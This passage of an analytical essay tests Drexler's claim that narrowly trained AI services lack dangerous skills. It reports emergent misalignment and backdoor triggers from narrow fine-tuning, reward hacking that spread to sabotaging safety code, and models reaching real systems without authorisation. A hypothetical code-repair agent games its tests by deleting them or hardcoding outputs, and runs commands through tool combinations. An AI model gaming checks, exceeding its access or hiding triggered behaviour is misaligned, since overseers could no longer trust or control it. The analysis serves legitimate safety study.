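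Drexler could fairly answer that Mythos Preview is a general model rather than a purpose-built service, and that breaking into software is not far from writing it. The second point makes his premise much less useful, though, because developers would need to know in advance which abilities are close to the task. Theorem-proving is clearly far from vision, but it is harder to tell from "write and repair code" that training on this task may also teach a model to take over a Linux machine.

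Evidence from other Claude models suggests that developers can partly hold back a skill of this kind. While training Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with ways to reduce its cyber abilities without reducing its other abilities. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the release, the model is better than Opus 4.6 overall but about the same on cyber tasks.

Opus 5 is a similar case. Anthropic reports that it improved on Opus 4.8 in agentic coding, or programming in many steps with software tools. According to the commentary *Claude Opus 5*, the model can't string many exploits together as Mythos 5 can, partly because Anthropic deliberately avoided training it on cyber tasks. The later Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the cyber evaluations Anthropic reports for it. The models also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure only the effect of the missing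 training.

A model can still develop cyber skills without cyber training. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that any such skill in the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 "likely emerges from its general capabilities, rather than targeted training". The choice of training tasks seems to affect how good a model becomes at attacking software more than whether it can do so at all.

### Narrow training with broad effects

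Training on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the problem. They then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no misaligned answers.

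The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, even though the assistant's answers were equally insecure. A developer who looked only at those answers would have seen no difference between the two training sets.

In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. It then gave misaligned answers to other questions only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would probably have found nothing wrong.

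*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, used environments much closer to commercial training. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real coding environments where cheating was possible. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, and it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research in 12% of tests. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though it still cheated.

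These experiments mostly concern what a model tends to do, while Drexler's claim about training concerns what it can do. GPT-4o was presumably able to write hostile answers before the fine-tuning. But the results weaken the case for predicting a service's conduct from its task, because training one behaviour in one domain changed the model's conduct in domains the training did not cover.

### What a service inherits

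Drexler's inequality describes a system that acquires each skill during training for its task. Today a company that wants an AI service usually starts with a general model from a large developer. It may fine-tune the model on its own task, or only write instructions and connect tools. In the second case, every skill comes from the general model.

Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove the other abilities. With reinforcement learning, the direction in which the training changes the weights is roughly

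E[ A · ∇ log π(a | o) ]

where π(a | o) is the probability that the model takes action a after observation o, A is how much better than expected the action turned out, and ∇ stands for the change in weights that would make the action more likely. The average, E, covers only situations that occur in training. If a translation service never sees a request to plan a route, no term in the average makes it better or worse at planning routes.

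Fine-tuning does not directly train a model to lose skills it doesn't use, but it can change them, because the model uses many of the same weights for different tasks. A model's route planning may therefore change even if fine-tuning never tests it. This would explain both why services inherit abilities and how fine-tuning on insecure code could affect a model's answers about human beings.

The cost argument also changes. In b > λc, a skill has to earn back what it costs. A service that starts from a general model gets the skill at no extra cost, and the company would have to spend money to remove it. Economies of scale favour this arrangement. If a general model costs G to develop, a specialised one costs S, and n services share the general model, sharing is cheaper whenever

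G/n < S

With a general model that costs 1,000 times as much as a specialised one, this happens once more than 1,000 services use it.

However, a large model is expensive to run, so a company with many customers may train a smaller model to copy only the skills its service needs. Drexler foresaw something like this when he wrote that developers could extract skills from a broad system and use them to build compact systems. His premise is more plausible for such a service, though the smaller model may still learn more than its developers intended.

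Drexler also suggests giving a system an external tool for a capability, so that the system won't develop the capability itself and people can see when it uses the tool. This works for a system that hasn't yet learned the capability, but a general model that can already find security flaws doesn't lose that skill when a company connects it to a security scanner.

### A code-repair service with ten tools

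Suppose a company builds a service that repairs bugs. The service receives a bug report and a copy of a program. In training, it gets a reward of 1 if all the program's tests pass and 0 if any fails. It has ten tools: list the files, read a file, search the code, edit a file, create a file, delete a file, run the tests, install a package, read online documentation, and submit the repair.

The company could print this list on a postcard. The number of ways to use the tools is much larger. With up to five calls, the number of possible sequences is

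10 + 10² + 10³ + 10⁴ + 10⁵ = 111,110

A reviewer who spent one second on each sequence would need about 31 hours. This count leaves out the arguments, such as which file to read or what text to write. If each tool had only 20 possible arguments, there would be 200 options at each step and about 322 billion sequences, which would take the reviewer more than 10,000 years. The real number is larger still, because an edit can contain any text and a real repair often takes far more than five calls.

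Most of these sequences are useless, such as listing the files five times, but several very different ones earn the full reward. Suppose a shop's program should add 20% tax to a price, and a test checks that 100 becomes 120. The service can earn the reward by correcting the calculation, deleting the test, changing the test to accept the wrong answer, or adding a line that returns 120 whenever the price is 100. If it adds that line, customers still pay the wrong amount at every other price.

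The company can block some of these shortcuts. If it makes the test files read-only, the service cannot delete or change them directly. If it checks the repair against hidden tests with other prices, the line that returns 120 no longer earns a reward. Each change makes honest repair more likely to be the best strategy, but the company has to anticipate each shortcut or discover it by watching the service.

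Tools can also combine to give an ability that none of them gives alone, which is how box surfing arose. The list has no tool for running arbitrary commands, but the service can still run one by writing it into the program and then running the tests, which run the program. A developer who looked only at the list might conclude that the service can't do this.

So the company has to enforce this limit by restricting what the whole computer can do while the tests run, not by leaving a tool off the list. For example, it can cut off the computer's access to the network and to other customers' files.

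### What the developer can claim

A customer who asks what this service will and won't do should get answers of different strength.

| Claim | Best evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot change the live website | Design: the service has no permission to do so | Someone sets the permissions wrongly or leaves a password in the code |
| It stops after 20 minutes or $5 of computing | Design: a separate program ends each run | The repaired code keeps running after the service has stopped |
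| It cannot find serious security flaws | Testing by people who try hard to bring out the skill | Better instructions or tools bring out a skill that the testers missed |
| It rarely tampers with tests | Testing on a large sample of repairs | Rare cases escape the sample |
| It behaves well in projects unlike those in the tests | Neither design nor testing settles this | An unfamiliar situation or a hidden instruction changes its behaviour |

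A developer can use the design to support claims about a service's permissions, time and budget, because a program outside the model enforces those limits whatever the model has learned. The limits cover less than they seem to, because a 20-minute limit applies only to the service's own work, and a flaw the service introduces may stay in the shop's software for years.

Skills need testing, but a failed attempt is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill, because the testers may have prompted the model badly or given it too little time. Success is much stronger evidence, since one working exploit proves that the model can write one.

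For behaviour, testing can limit how often something happens under the same conditions. If the service tampers with tests in a fraction p of repairs, the chance of seeing no tampering in n independent repairs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of repairs involved tampering, the chance of finding none in 300 repairs would be about 5%. A developer who checks 300 repairs and finds no tampering can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. For a service that makes 50,000 repairs a day, a rate just below 1% would still mean almost 500 cases of tampering daily.

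The calculation assumes that the repairs in the test resemble those in use, so it doesn't apply to a project in an unfamiliar language or a file where an attacker has hidden instructions. The model with a hidden trigger is an extreme case, since it could pass any number of tests without the trigger and fail as soon as the trigger appeared. The developer can add more kinds of test, but the results would still apply only to the conditions those tests cover.

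A test result also applies only to the model tested. If the company replaces the general model with a newer one, the skills can change even if the tools, reward and task description stay the same. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview has substantially greater cyber ability than Opus 4.6, its next-best model at the time. A code-repair service that switched from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview would have become much better at attacking software, and nothing in its environment would have shown the change.

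### Limits on the role

Drexler would probably reply that his claim doesn't require services to lack dangerous skills, because people can limit a service's role. A locksmith who works as a bank teller still knows how to open locks, but the bank decides which keys she carries and who counts the money after her shift.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* already takes this position. Drexler describes how organisations carry out large projects: some people propose plans, others choose between them, teams do bounded parts of the work within a set budget, and reviewers look for problems. AI systems could fill many of these roles while people make the main decisions. On this view, trust comes from the structure, so no single component has to be reliable. A note to the essay lists reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the intended task) and changed conditions among the remaining risks,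 which Drexler regards as problems of engineering and governance.

Parts of Drexler's 2019 report support the same reply. He wrote that open-ended learning could produce skills for bounded tasks, and that safe translation might even require broad knowledge of the world. He also proposed monitoring which other services a system uses. For example, if a system that organises food production starts using services for making nerve poisons, this should trigger a warning even if nobody understands the system's internal reasoning.

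This version of the argument is much stronger because it doesn't depend on predicting what training leaves out. If the code-repair service has no network access, it can't attack another company's computers, however skilled the model is. Developers can also impose such limits on existing models without retraining them.

The claim depends on the limits working. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment run by another company. Isolation also failed in the Hugging Face break-in. In both cases, the developers had deliberately removed some safeguards for testing, so the incidents don't show how often limits fail in ordinary use. By September, however, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic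 misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of the uncertainty such incidents created.

A service can also do many kinds of harm while staying within its role. A code-repair service has to write code that other people will run, so any permission that lets it make repairs also lets it add flaws. Drexler himself gives the example of XiaoIce, a chatbot that forms supportive emotional relationships with its users, and whose developers trained it partly to make conversations as long as possible. It can absorb far too much of a person's attention without doing anything outside its purpose.

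A bounded task doesn't rule out bad motives. The Claude models that formed cartels in the vending simulation had only one simulated year to trade. Drexler could object that their goal, to make as much money as possible, had no upper limit. That objection is reasonable, but many businesses will want services with this kind of goal.

Reviewers can catch some of the harmful changes that permissions allow. Suppose each of three reviewing systems misses a harmful change 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of cases. If they always miss the same changes, the figure is 10%, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. Three copies of one general model are likely to miss many of the same changes. Drexler recommends diverse systems with opposing roles partly for this reason, but diversity is harder to achieve when thousands of services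 build on the same few models.

Limits on the role also don't make the question of skills go away. If q is the chance that the limits fail and D is the damage the service could do when they fail, the expected damage is

q × D

If Drexler is right about training, it would keep D small by leaving out dangerous abilities, while limits on the role keep q small. A specialised service might have both protections. When a service is built on a general model, D depends on whatever the model can do, and q may as well, because a more capable model is better at finding gaps in its restrictions. Upgrading the model without changing its permissions may therefore raise both D and q.
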